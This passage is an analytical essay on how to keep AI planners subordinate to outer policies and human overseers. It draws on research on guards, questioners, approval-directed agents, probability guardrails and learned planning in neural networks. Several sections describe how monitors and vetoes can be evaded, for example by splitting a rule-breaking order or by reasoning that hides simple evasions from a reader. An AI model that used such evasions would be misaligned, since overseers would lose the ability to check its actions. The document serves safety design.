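Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose a design that combines a limit on options with a veto. A Moral Module determines which types of action are permissible, $\Phi$. A Decision-Making Module, which can contain almost any AI agent, proposes the most effective action of those types. A Guard then blocks the action if it doesn't fit any of them:

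$$\Phi = \mathrm{MM}(o), \qquad p = \mathrm{DMM}(\Phi, o), \qquad c = \mathrm{Guard}(p, \Phi, o)$$

Here $o$ is what the system observes. The Moral Module stores reasons as explicit rules, some of which have priority over others, so people can read and challenge its reasons for permitting something. A Moral Advisor, such as a supervisor or a committee, corrects the module when it gets a case wrong.

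Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an AI therapist. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The Moral Module has a rule to protect private information, including the patient's location, so the therapist does nothing. The Moral Advisor objects that the therapist should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The module then adds a rule to report such risks and gives it priority over the privacy rule.

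In the next case, the patient also asks the therapist not to intervene. The module has a rule to follow patients' wishes but no priority between that rule and the duty to report, so it permits both reporting and staying silent. The Decision-Making Module then chooses between them, partly based on its own objective. An outer policy should keep the decision here. It could ask a person when a conflict is unresolved, so that the choice doesn't depend on what the planner counts as effective.

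The Guard catches other mistakes. For example, it can block the call if the Decision-Making Module tries to report the risk to a number that doesn't belong to an emergency service. But the Guard uses the same list $\Phi$ as the Decision-Making Module, so if the Moral Module wrongly permits something, both act on the mistake. The two checks therefore aren't independent, and the 0.6% in the table doesn't apply.

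The design also leaves open how much the planner learns about the rules. The Moral Module can send its reasons to the Decision-Making Module, which would help the planner find acceptable actions but also predict the Guard's decisions. Alternatively, the Moral Module can hide morally relevant observations from the planner, which restricts its world model.

The therapy cases are worked examples, so they show how the parts fit together but not how reliably they would work. Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They leave it to future work to measure how well the full system follows its rules and how much performance it loses.

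### A planner with a legal and an ethical checker

Hayashi, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A New Planning Agent Architecture that Efficiently Integrates an Online Planner*, built and ran a system with a planner, a legal checker and an ethical checker. It moves personal data between seven computers, some outside the European Union, to produce recommendations. The planner generates plans in order of increasing cost and sends each one to the legal checker. After collecting up to 16 legal plans, it sends them to the ethical checker, which ranks them on six criteria, starting with technical safety, then the sensitivity of the data, then bias. A lower criterion matters only when plans tie on every higher one.

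They tested the system in eight scenarios, most of which changed something while a plan was under way. In one, the system had already loaded a piece of data when a user withdrew permission to send it outside the EU. The legal checker rejected the plan, and the planner found another that used different data. In another, a computer on the chosen route suddenly became less safe, and the ethical checker switched to a safer route.

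The measurements concern speed. In the simplest version, the checkers repeatedly queried the planner for facts, and the basic scenario took 16,916 messages between modules. Storing a copy of the relevant facts in each checker reduced that to 25 and cut average computing time across all eight scenarios by about half. Separate checkers can therefore be fast enough for small problems, although one scenario still took 50 seconds. Nobody tested the system with a planner whose search exploited the checkers' mistakes.

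The design has two features that would cause trouble with such a planner. The legal checker approves a plan if each action is legal on its own, so it could miss a violation that arises only from a combination of actions, as with the split glove order. The ethical checker picks the best of the 16 plans it receives without judging whether any is good enough, so it would choose the least bad plan if all of them were bad.

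The planner also decides which plans the ethical checker sees, and it selects them by cost alone. If there are 100 legal plans and the most ethical one is equally likely to be anywhere in the order of cost, that plan reaches the checker only 16% of the time. If ethical plans tend to cost more, the chance is lower. The planner therefore has the same power over the checker that Romer and Rosenthal's official has over voters, even though their only conflict is the planner's preference for low-cost plans.

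Hayashi and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest having the planner choose its candidates from several points of view, or consulting the checkers during the search to guide it. Guidance would bring better plans to the ethical checker, but it would also apply the rules to the options searched instead of the finished proposal, and a strong planner can find the checkers' mistakes during that search. The outer policy could limit that risk by reserving a separate check for the finished proposal.

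## If the planner is kept limited, which part of the system does the long-range thinking?

A check on the finished proposal catches only the problems the checker can foresee. Some problems take months to appear, and the five conditions keep the planner from looking that far ahead. If a task needs that foresight, another part of the system has to supply it, and that part may then need its own restraints.

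### A year of cheap orders

Suppose the clinic buys gloves every week from one of two suppliers, and supplier A is €40 cheaper per order than supplier B. The planner proposes A every time. After 26 weeks without an order, B closes the clinic's account, and A raises its price by €150 an order. If the clinic had bought from B every fourth week, B would have kept the account open and A would not have raised its price. Those 13 orders would have cost an extra €520 over the year, while the price rise costs €3,900 over the remaining 26 weeks.

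Every part of the system worked as designed. The query-scoped objective assigned no value to later prices. The world model contained this week's prices but nothing about when suppliers close accounts. The firewall hid earlier orders, so no call could count them. The search budget covered a few hundred options for one order, while a year of weekly choices between two suppliers allows $2^{52}$ sequences, or about 4.5 quadrillion. The outer policy had no grounds for a veto, because each order was permitted, honestly described and the cheapest available.

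The outer policy could do the long-range thinking itself. It would need a score for the whole year, a model of how suppliers behave, a record of past orders, and enough search to compare purchasing patterns, all of which the designers withheld from the planner. An outer policy with these would be a planner that can also place orders, so the test of subordination would then apply to whatever part of it does the planning.

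A person can also do the long-range thinking beforehand and put the result in a rule, such as a cap of 75% on any supplier's share of recent orders. No part of the running system then has to plan a year ahead, but the rule covers only a danger that somebody foresaw.

*Corrigibility = Tool-ness?*, an essay on what would make an AI system correctable, helps explain why this danger is easy to miss. People make plans with gaps and use tools to fill them. A good tool fills its gap without disturbing the rest of the plan. The clinic's weekly orders look like separate gaps, but each order from A brings B closer to closing the account. According to the essay, the user of a tool-like AI keeps the main responsibility for choosing the problem and dividing it up, so the manager would have to notice that the orders are connected. One reader objected that people may also want a correctable AI to do sweeping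 things that require deep reasoning about what they want. Four proposed designs offer the manager more help than an ordinary tool would.

### Questioners that only answer yes or no

In a work of fiction, Yudkowsky lists principles for a machine that does one limited task. The characters want the theory ready in case they ever have to build such a machine in a hurry. Most of the principles restrict one of the five parts of a call.

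| Part | Principles for a limited-task machine |
|---|---|
| Objective | The task has limits in space, time, knowledge and effort. Scores run from 0 to 1. Plans should have few side effects, and each stage looks no further than its own result |
| World model | The machine doesn't model minds in detail, and it thinks about one domain at a time |
| Memory | Separate copies of the machine handle separate stages |
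| Search | The machine stops at an adequate solution and prefers ordinary means to exotic ones |
| Acceptance | Separate components ask about long-range effects. Operators do vital steps themselves where they can, and they can switch off both the machine and anything it builds |

Other principles apply to the whole machine. Designers should list what the machine may do rather than what it may not, and it should think in concepts that its operators share. It should raise an alarm if a plan depends on extremely unlikely events. It shouldn't contain a full statement of human values, because a single sign error would make it pursue the worst outcomes. It also shouldn't be conscious, for moral reasons.

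The separate components, or *questioners*, do the long-range thinking. A planner with a one-day horizon proposes an order, and a questioner predicts whether the order will have effects over the next year. The questioner may look further ahead and use more computation than the planner because it answers only yes or no and never builds a plan. Its answer can trigger a warning but never feeds back into the planner's search. At the clinic, a questioner with access to the order history could warn the manager in the third month that the clinic is about to depend on one supplier.

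But a series of warnings can steer a search. Twenty yes-or-no answers, with each question chosen in light of the last answer, can single out one plan in a million. If the outer policy calls the planner again after every warning, the whole system searches for long-range plans even though no component does so alone. Designers can prevent this by having each warning stop the task and go to a person, here the manager, who then has to invent the remedy. Buying from B every fourth week is easy to think of, but a questioner helps much less when the solution is harder to find than the problem.

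### A judge made of small judgements

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed *approval-directed* agents. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\left[\text{rating}(a)\right]$$

An approval-directed agent uses its overseer's approval to make every decision, whereas MONA uses approval in training. The overseer therefore does the long-range thinking. An approval-directed chess player makes the moves that its overseer would consider good, even if it could find better ones. Similarly, a manager who would never think about losing B would get a year of orders from A.

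*Amplification* is a way to build a better overseer. A person splits a hard question into smaller ones, gives them to copies of the current agent, and combines the answers. Engineers train a new agent on these combined judgements and repeat the process, so the overseer only has to be slightly more capable than the agent at each step. At the clinic, one copy could work out A's share of recent orders, another could check how long B keeps idle accounts open, and a third could estimate what A would charge without competition. With those answers, the manager would rate an occasional order from B above the cheapest order, although no copy had planned the year's orders.

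Christiano expects mistakes in this design to be mild. If an apathetic overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent does careless work but doesn't pursue a distorted goal. He would also have the agent choose its internal steps by the overseer's approval, so that no part of it searches for errors in the ratings.

The overseer's ratings still have to reflect how minor a needless detour is compared with a bridge collapse. Suppose an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. The agent would take the detour only if the overseer would rate it above about 0.99 even when the bridge is sound.

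A critic objected that a search through everything the agent could do would find a sequence of actions whose description brainwashes the overseer into approving it. A defender replied that the agent should submit single actions instead of sequences, and that the overseer should be smarter than the process that suggests those actions. The defender conceded that even a dumb process would find actions the overseer misjudges if it searched long enough, so the design also needs a limit on how long the search runs.

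Experience can also mislead the overseer. For 26 weeks every order from A goes well, so the manager has more and more reason to approve the next one. One participant in a discussion of approval argued that overseers need to reason that "things like this have worked before". But this reasoning can bring back the risks of judging by results, even if the overseer never sees the result of the action under review.

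As the process continues, the combined system may make decisions too subtle for the person at the top to understand. Christiano regards this as an advantage, since the system would otherwise be no wiser than that person. It also makes subordination harder to test. Each copy might pass the test alone even if the long-range thinking happens through the combination of their questions and answers, so a tester would have to examine the whole system.

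### Services under human direction

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each perform tasks for people. He criticises the habit of picturing it as the mind of a rational agent with its own aims. The reference article *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes him describing agents as "a class of service-providing products" rather than a necessary engine of progress.

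The clinic might use one service to compare prices, another to forecast supply problems and a third to audit past purchases. The forecasting service can forecast years ahead because its task ends when it delivers a report. The manager decides which reports to commission and what to do about them, and no service that makes long-term forecasts can place orders.

The weakness is that the manager has to know which report to ask for. A busy manager might buy another service that decides which services to call and acts on their results. That service would have the forecasts, the order history and the power to buy, so it would be the kind of planner the division was meant to avoid. Drexler argues that an agent and a set of services organise similar functions differently, and that the services give people more opportunities to keep the system safe. This is persuasive as long as the services stay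 separate, but dividing the work doesn't by itself stop someone from combining them. To keep them separate, the coordinating service could, for example, be allowed to recommend reports but not to place orders.

### A predictor without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose *Scientist AI*, a system that explains and predicts. Its world model generates causal theories that fit the data, and an inference machine weighs these theories to return $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of an answer $Y$ given a question $X$. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system poses the dangers of an uncontrolled agent only if it combines intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world. Scientist AI is meant to have the intelligence but no goals. It can only return probabilities, and it keeps no memory between queries.

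The outer policy could query the planner for the probability that the clinic will have only one supplier in a year if it always buys the cheapest gloves, and the probability if every fourth order goes to B. If the answers were 80% and 5%, the manager would know what to do. This helps more than a questioner does, because the manager can compare remedies. But the manager still has to think of the remedies and choose between them.

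Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a program could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to reach a goal and carry out the answers, which would turn the predictor into an agent. Asking for plans can also bring back some of the old dangers, because choosing plans that are likely to succeed resembles maximising a reward. They propose using another copy of Scientist AI as a *guardrail*, which estimates the probability of harm and blocks anything above a threshold. They add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards. Like the questioner, the guardrail is outside the planner's limits and has to be very capable.

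Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the safety argument formally. They put any agency the system needs into a *scaffold*, which is code that calls the predictor and follows criteria that people can audit. Training may never reward the predictor for what its predictions bring about. A predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount. Their theorem states that at any stage of training,

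$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\, R_{\text{shell}}$$

The paper groups untrained, randomly initialised predictors by their score on the training objective. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply such a fraction. If the fraction were one in a billion and training could multiply it by a thousand, the bound would be one in a million. The paper argues that the fraction should be tiny because a difficult harm would require the predictor to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many queries. It argues that the multiplier should be small because training does not reward that coordination. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured either number.

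The theorem is about hidden aims in the predictor, but the clinic can lose its second supplier, B, even if the predictor has none. In the 2026 design, the guardrail withholds an output if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, by at least a threshold $\alpha$. Suppose the clinic uses the same rule for orders, with $\alpha = 0.3$, and each order from A raises the log-odds of losing B by 0.2. The guardrail passes every order, but 26 orders together raise the log-odds by 5.2, which takes the probability of losing B from 2% to 79%.

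Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit on the total risk from everything the system does. Their safety argument assumes that a guardrail with a perfectly accurate predictor would stay within that limit, but the series of glove orders shows how this can fail. The scaffold could keep a running total and stop when it reaches 1, which would happen after five orders, when the probability of losing B is about 5%. To do this, the scaffold must keep a record of earlier orders and identify which harm to add up. The 2026 paper leaves the safety of scaffolds that act as agents to other work.

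The scaffold may also have to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts. Staff may continue to buy from B if they read that B will probably keep the account open, and may stop if they read that B will probably close it, so either forecast would prove accurate. Bengio and colleagues have the scaffold choose by explicit, audited criteria. At the clinic, choosing a forecast would amount to choosing the suppliers, so the decision belongs to the outer policy.

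### How the conditions affect one another

For the clinic, the best arrangement is probably to let a predictor or questioner look ahead but not act, and to have the manager turn its warnings into rules. This works as long as the manager can think of the possible remedies and compare them. If a task needs thousands of candidate strategies, a program has to generate them, and that program is another internal planner, which needs its own conditions to keep it subordinate.

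Some of the conditions make others more effective. A planner with no model of the outer policy can't predict which bad proposals will get past the veto. An information firewall keeps the planner from starting each search with the best results of earlier ones, which would undermine the limit set by the search budget. A query-scoped objective makes the firewall easier to maintain because it gives the planner less incentive to look for gaps.

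However, short queries can undermine a limit on search strength, as happens when a quantilizer selects each step of a plan separately. Suppose staff choose between orders A and B at random each week, and A is cheaper. They would choose A 26 times in a row about once in 67 million half-years. A quantilizer that picks each week's order from the cheaper half of what staff would do is certain to choose A all 26 times. Planning the half-year in one call restores the limit, but the planner then has to look 26 weeks ahead.

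A short horizon also conflicts with keeping side effects small, because a planner has to predict side effects before it can avoid them. Leaving people out of the world model makes this worse, since the planner can't predict how its plans affect them. A planner told to minimise its effects might also cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient dies anyway, because a survivor would go on to change the world. Yudkowsky's principles therefore assign some questions about side effects to a separate questioner.

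The outer policy also needs a way to give the planner a reason for each refusal. A free-text explanation could reveal a lot about the outer policy, but without any explanation the planner may repeat its mistake. A code chosen from eight fixed reasons carries at most three bits, though a planner that remembers 20 refusals could accumulate up to 60 bits. The outer policy can limit this by passing on only the latest code and erasing it when the task ends.

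Each restriction also tends to produce more refusals, and every retry adds to the search. If a planner with no model of people returns an acceptable proposal one time in five, a budget of 100 options per call allows about 500 options per accepted order. If the budget covers the whole task instead and runs out, the clinic gets its default order and the manager has to work out what to do next.

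## Can the conditions be applied to planning that a network has learned by itself?

Designers can cap how many options a planner examines only if they can locate its search. Suppose the clinic replaces its planner and outer policy with a single neural network that learns the whole purchasing task. If planning ahead earns reward, the network may learn to do it, but its objective, facts and search will be spread through millions of learned weights. Keeping a separate planner doesn't rule this out, because the outer policy may also be a neural network, and limits on the planner won't stop that network from learning to plan.

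### Planning without a planning module

The Sokoban network has no separate world model, so Bush and colleagues looked for its plans with probes, which are simple classifiers that make predictions from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When they made the player stand still for five steps before its first move, the routes became more accurate, as one would expect if the network used the time to search.

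A readable plan may still have no effect on behavior, so the researchers edited it. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the network normally took the short one. They added activity that marked the short route as unused and pointed the player or a box toward the long one. When they edited the player's path, the network took the long route 90–99% of the time, depending on which of its three layers they changed. When they edited a box's path, it did so 56–81% of the time. Random edits of similar size worked at most 34% of the time on average.

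The chess engine Leela Chess Zero shows why this matters for search budgets. It normally combines a neural network with a Monte Carlo tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and studied about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved in a single pass and a weaker network did not. In one, white sacrifices a knight, black captures it, and white's rook gives checkmate. They replaced the network's activity on one square at a time with activity from a slightly different position. Doing this on the square where the third move would land lowered the odds of the correct first move by enough to cut a 50% probability to 13%. The same change on the most sensitive of the less relevant squares would have cut it only to 37%.

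A probe could also read the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, counting each player's turn separately. Leela would therefore still look ahead if a designer set its search budget to zero. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, although its look-ahead behavior varies greatly with the position.

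### Planned words in language models

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, so it could in principle write every sentence without planning ahead. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, does so. They gave it the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". To study how it did this, they built an approximate copy of the model whose activity divides into *features*, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

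Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different line that led up to "habit". The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method can show that a model planned a particular line, but failing to find a plan is only weak evidence that the model didn't have one.

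*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an internal representation must cause a later word and also shape the words that lead up to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses similar criteria. In Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test, a model completes a sentence about someone who handles financial records. To write "an" instead of "a", the model must already represent "accountant". Among the Qwen-3 models they tested, the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the "accountant" features made successful models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them helped models that had failed.

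Rhymes gave weaker results. Editing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the final rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models. However, the new line led up to the new rhyme no better than the old line did, so the features influenced the rhyme but did little to shape the words before it.

By contrast, *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and calls this kind of planning universal. The researchers too could change a rhyme by altering activity at the end of the first line. They also removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to finish what remained. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words in the line had been leading up to it. Subject matter might explain part of this, since a first line about light makes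 a second line about night more likely even without planning.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) helps explain the disagreement. In the largest models of three families, probes could decode the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. But when that activity was replaced with activity from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, up to 63% of the time. The replacement had little effect on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B because they drew the rhyme from the last word of the first line. In models like these two, altering that word's activity may be closer to changing the poem's first line than to changing a plan.

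### Does short-sighted training prevent planning?

In ordinary training, a bad prediction late in a sentence also adjusts the computation at earlier words, so a model can learn to prepare for what comes later. If $\ell_j$ is the prediction error at word $j$, and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the model uses them at word $i$, training follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \sum_i \sum_{j\ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

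In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) removed every term of the training gradient through which the loss at a later word $j$ affects the computation at an earlier word $i$. This applies the idea behind MONA within a sentence, since success at a later word no longer reinforces preparation at an earlier one.

This change greatly worsened performance on an artificial task that required preparation. In one version, the ordinary model had an error of 0.003 and the short-sighted model 1.03, while always answering zero gave 1.26. On ordinary text, the change did little harm to GPT-2, a small model. Its error rose from 3.28 to 3.40, compared with 5.33 for a model that could see only the current word, so the short-sighted model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 mostly helps its later predictions by accident,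 because what is useful for the present word is also useful afterward. The harm from short-sighted training grew with model size up to 2.8 billion parameters, so it could be much greater for a model capable of running a clinic's purchasing.

Even this training can't prevent look-ahead within a single prediction. Leela's network learns to choose moves by predicting, for one position at a time, how often a tree search visited each move, and it also learns to predict who will win. Neither task rewards a move for making later predictions easier, yet the network learned to look ahead because that helps it predict the choices of a search that looks ahead. A purchasing network trained to imitate an experienced manager's orders could likewise learn to look ahead as the manager does.

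Behavior alone may not show whether a network is planning or imitating. One proposed test asks a language model to choose between two neutral labels, one of which stands for an offensive phrase. If the model avoids that label more often when it will have to repeat the phrase, it might be accepting a worse prediction now to get better ones later. A critic objected that a model that only predicts the next word of an inoffensive assistant's reply would avoid the label too. Similarly, the clinic couldn't tell from one careful order whether its network had planned the next ten orders or copied the habits of someone who had.

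### How far each condition reaches

| Condition | Through training | By reading or editing the network | What needs a separate module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-scoped objective | Reward only what happens within the call | Replace the goal of a particular plan | Stating exactly what the search maximises |
| Restricted world model | Leave facts out of the training data | Look for withheld facts, or cut a known path | Listing everything the planner can predict |
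| Information firewall | Keep later rewards from training earlier calls | Erase internal activity between calls | A clear boundary around each call |
| Search budget | Train a smaller network | Limit repeated computation and written reasoning | Counting the options examined |
| Veto | Teach the network to refuse | Check a decoded plan before the network acts | Rules that the planner's training can't change |

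Editing comes closer to setting a network's goal than query-scoped rewards do. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, replaced "rabbit" with "green". But researchers have to find the right features each time. Nobody in these experiments read out a network's whole objective. Seeing that a Sokoban network is heading for a particular square doesn't show which squares it would prefer in an unfamiliar puzzle.

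For the world model, a probe could test whether the clinic's network has learned which requests the manager approves. The result would need careful interpretation, because the rhyme experiments show that a probe can find information the network doesn't use, and a failed probe may only mean that the network stores the information in another form. Designers can also try to cut the path the information takes. Jenner and colleagues set to zero a single number, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, that links the square of the third move to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of puzzles, this lowered the odds of the correct move at least as much as a drop in its probability from 50% to 18% would. The edit resembles the missing links in LCDT, but its smaller effect in the other puzzles suggests that the information often has other routes. Some knowledge of approvals also has to stay,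 because the theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that a network that reliably gets orders approved must have learned how approvals work.

A firewall is the easiest condition to apply from outside. Engineers can start each call to a language model with a fresh prompt, or reset the activity that a network like the Sokoban player carries from one step to the next. But in a network that handles purchasing continuously, nothing marks where one call ends. Blocking information inside the network is harder. Ma and Rui traced most of the rhyme information at Gemma's line break to five attention heads, which move information between words. Altering any one head alone had no measurable effect, so an engineer who tested components one at a time would have missed the channel.

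Engineers can also limit a network's size and the number of computing steps it takes for each output. This limits its computation but not the number of options it compares, because a network can examine many in parallel. The Sokoban network, for example, extended several routes at once. If a network can get more computing steps by taking extra actions, as the one that paced back and forth did, the limit has to cover the whole task rather than just each output.

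A veto remains useful because an outer policy can refuse an order however the network arrived at it. Probes might let the policy refuse earlier, when the decoded plan first includes two orders of €2,900. Training the network to avoid plans that set off the probe would be risky, because this training would also favour plans that the probe can't decode.

A veto that the network has learned by itself is less dependable. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports 8,648 puzzles in which the middle layers of Leela's network had the right move and the last layers discarded it. In 97% of them, the network itself estimated better winning chances for the discarded move. The last layers were biased towards cautious play, and steering the network against this bias recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. One part of a network can therefore veto another's planning,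 but nobody chose the standard for this veto, and a modest edit removed much of its effect. The finding also complicates any alarm based on decoded plans, because a network may form a plan and not carry it out.

Designers can write down the objective, list the facts and count the options only when the planner is a separate module. But if the clinic trains its outer policy to reproduce the planner's accepted proposals, the outer policy may also learn to plan, much as Leela's network did from its search. Simple checks in ordinary code, such as a weekly spending total, don't carry this risk.

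### Written reasoning as a planner

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Maar and colleagues call planning *explicit* when the plan is part of the model's output and *implicit* when it exists only in the model's internal activity. Explicit reasoning gives designers something close to a separate module. The clinic could limit the reasoning's length, delete it between calls, and have the outer policy check it for signs that the assistant is working around the manager.

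A model's written reasoning may not match its internal computation. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and explain how it did so. It described adding the ones and carrying the 1. Internally, it had estimated the rough size of the answer and worked out the last digit along separate paths, then combined them. The explanation was a plausible imitation of explanations in its training data. Maar and colleagues cite 2023 research by Turpin and others in which models nudged toward a wrong answer often wrote reasoning that justified it. In such cases, the conclusion comes before the argument, so a reader who checks only the argument learns little about why the model reached that conclusion.

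A model can also use the words it writes as time to compute. In experiments on multiplication, Wu and colleagues found signs that a model can use meaningless filler words to prepare an answer, and that short-sighted training may take this ability away. If that holds for larger models, such training could make written reasoning a more complete record of planning, while making the model somewhat less capable.

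Short plans are probably more likely than long ones to stay out of a model's written reasoning. A model does a limited amount of computation for each word, so it would struggle to compare a year of purchasing patterns without writing down intermediate results. Splitting €5,800 into two orders takes a single step, which a model could easily do internally and then describe as a convenient delivery schedule. Someone reading the written reasoning is therefore better able to catch an elaborate scheme than a simple evasion.

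Hanna and Ameisen found little complex hidden planning in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, which is mildly reassuring about models of that size. They suspect that reinforcement learning creates more pressure to plan. A model that learns from existing text is given the correct "an" even if it predicted "a", but a model that learns from its own output has to continue from its mistake. Assistants that learn from the results of long tasks are under more pressure to plan than the models in these experiments were.

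### Hidden planners and explicit ones

Researchers disagree about whether the main danger is planning that a network has learned or the planner that its designers built. Byrnes considers the explicit planner the central problem in designs that have one. He has in mind a system with a world model, a planner, and an evaluator that learns from rewards which plans are good. The obvious failure is that, with every part working, the planner finds a harmful plan, the evaluator scores it highly, and the system carries it out.

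Byrnes thinks a second, hidden planner is unlikely to develop inside the world model, because programmers would design the world model to search efficiently among plausible accounts of the world rather than among all possible computer programs. Training would therefore be a very inefficient way to build another planner there, when the system already has one. He also thinks such a planner would be easy to guard against if it did appear.

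A critic recommends looking at where the system's ability comes from. If most of it comes from the world model, a planner within that model could be more capable than the evaluator and offer plans that score well while serving other goals. The critic later described a more gradual route that starts without a rival planner. The world model begins to predict which plans will meet the system's goals, and its predictions are better than the evaluator's own scores. The evaluator then learns to pass those predictions along, until the system is guided by the world model's representation of its goals. Byrnes agrees that the evaluator is simple, roughly a sum of good and bad associations, but holds that past rewards still determine which thoughts score well.

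The gradual version is more worrying for a clinic because it can happen without any deliberate deception. If the planner labels each proposal "within the rules" and the label is right for a year, training can teach the outer policy to rely on the label, just as it can teach the policy to stop checking with the manager. Keeping the label out of the outer policy's input would prevent this.

The experiments support each side in a different kind of system. The Sokoban network and the language models had no built-in planner, so any planning had to develop in the network. For systems like these, the learned planner is the central case. Leela is closer to the design Byrnes has in mind, and its network learned to look ahead even though a tree search was available. This is only partial evidence against him, since the look-ahead arose in the part that picks moves and served the same goal as the search.

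## Which conditions survive competition for stronger planning?

Keeping the planner in a separate module gives designers a place to set limits, but the developer still has to sell the product. If a rival's unrestricted assistant keeps a clinic's shelves stocked for less money, the clinic may buy that one, even if the developer's limits work as intended.

### Tools, agents and services

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that limited systems will lose this competition. A tool AI supplies information and leaves people to act on it, as a navigation program does by displaying a route. An agent AI acts by itself, like a self-driving car. Gwern expects buyers to prefer agents because directions are only a means to what buyers want, which is to reach their destination.

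Faster planning adds to the pressure to remove human approval. Suppose the clinic's planner takes ten hours to find an order and the manager takes two hours to approve it. Removing the manager would cut the total from twelve hours to ten. If a better planner finds the order in six minutes, the total is 2.1 hours, and removing the manager would make the process 21 times as fast. The approval still takes two hours, but it now accounts for about 95% of the total. In general, if people account for a fraction $h$ of the time a process takes, speeding up the rest can make the whole process at most $1/h$ times as fast.

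Gwern describes how people became a handicap in "advanced chess", in which humans and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used programs to catch blunders. Later, people mostly picked from moves the programs suggested. From around 2007, victories increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. An outer policy that is worse at purchasing than its planner could become a similar handicap. But the clinic needs a veto because its planner's score leaves things out, whereas a chess program's goal is exactly right.

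The essay also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because an agent can choose what to learn about. Suppose a trial order with a new supplier costs the clinic €100 extra, and the supplier has a 30% chance of being €20 cheaper on each of the next 50 orders. The trial saves €300 on average, or €200 after subtracting the extra cost. A planner with a query-scoped objective counts only the €100, so it never proposes the trial. The outer policy can recover the benefit by asking the planner which supplier to test, but only if somebody thinks of that query.

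Gwern reasons that an agent with enough data to learn when acting doesn't help should do at least as well as a tool, since it can always choose not to act. The same reasoning applies to any limit on a planner, since an unrestricted planner could always behave like a restricted one. But a planner that scores its proposals with a flawed measure doesn't learn to stop searching when more search makes them worse, so a limit can improve its results.

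Drexler makes the opposite economic case, arguing that AI systems deliver value through services and that a single general agent offers no compelling value beyond them. On his account, competition makes systems focus more closely on their tasks, human oversight adds value, and developers have little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. The small loss from delaying such decisions supports the last claim. For example, a clinic that chooses its main suppliers once a year loses almost nothing by thinking about it for a day. Drexler also warns that competition may favour advisory systems whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons, which would include a planner that is good at getting the manager to say yes.

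A reassessment of the services model four years later still found little extra value in general agents, but concluded that developers would probably build them anyway because language models had made this easier. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the simpler explanation that laboratories make AIs agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. One critic of Gwern's argument accepts that agents are useful but expects specialisation, with most of the intelligence coming from large models that learn to predict fixed data.

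A system made of an outer policy and an internal planner combines the two kinds of system in this dispute. The whole system is an agent because it can act without a person, and the planner is a tool inside it. Gwern's point about speed is therefore a much stronger reason to drop the manager's approval than to drop a check in ordinary code, which takes milliseconds. The point about intelligence is a reason to loosen the limits on the planner itself.

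### Four tests of survival

Whether a condition lasts probably depends on four things. The first is how much performance a system gives up by accepting it. The second is whether that loss grows as planning improves, because a limit that barely reduces performance today may later reduce it more than developers will accept. The third is whether developers want the condition for their own reasons, such as saving money or avoiding embarrassing mistakes. The fourth is whether outsiders can verify that a system meets it.

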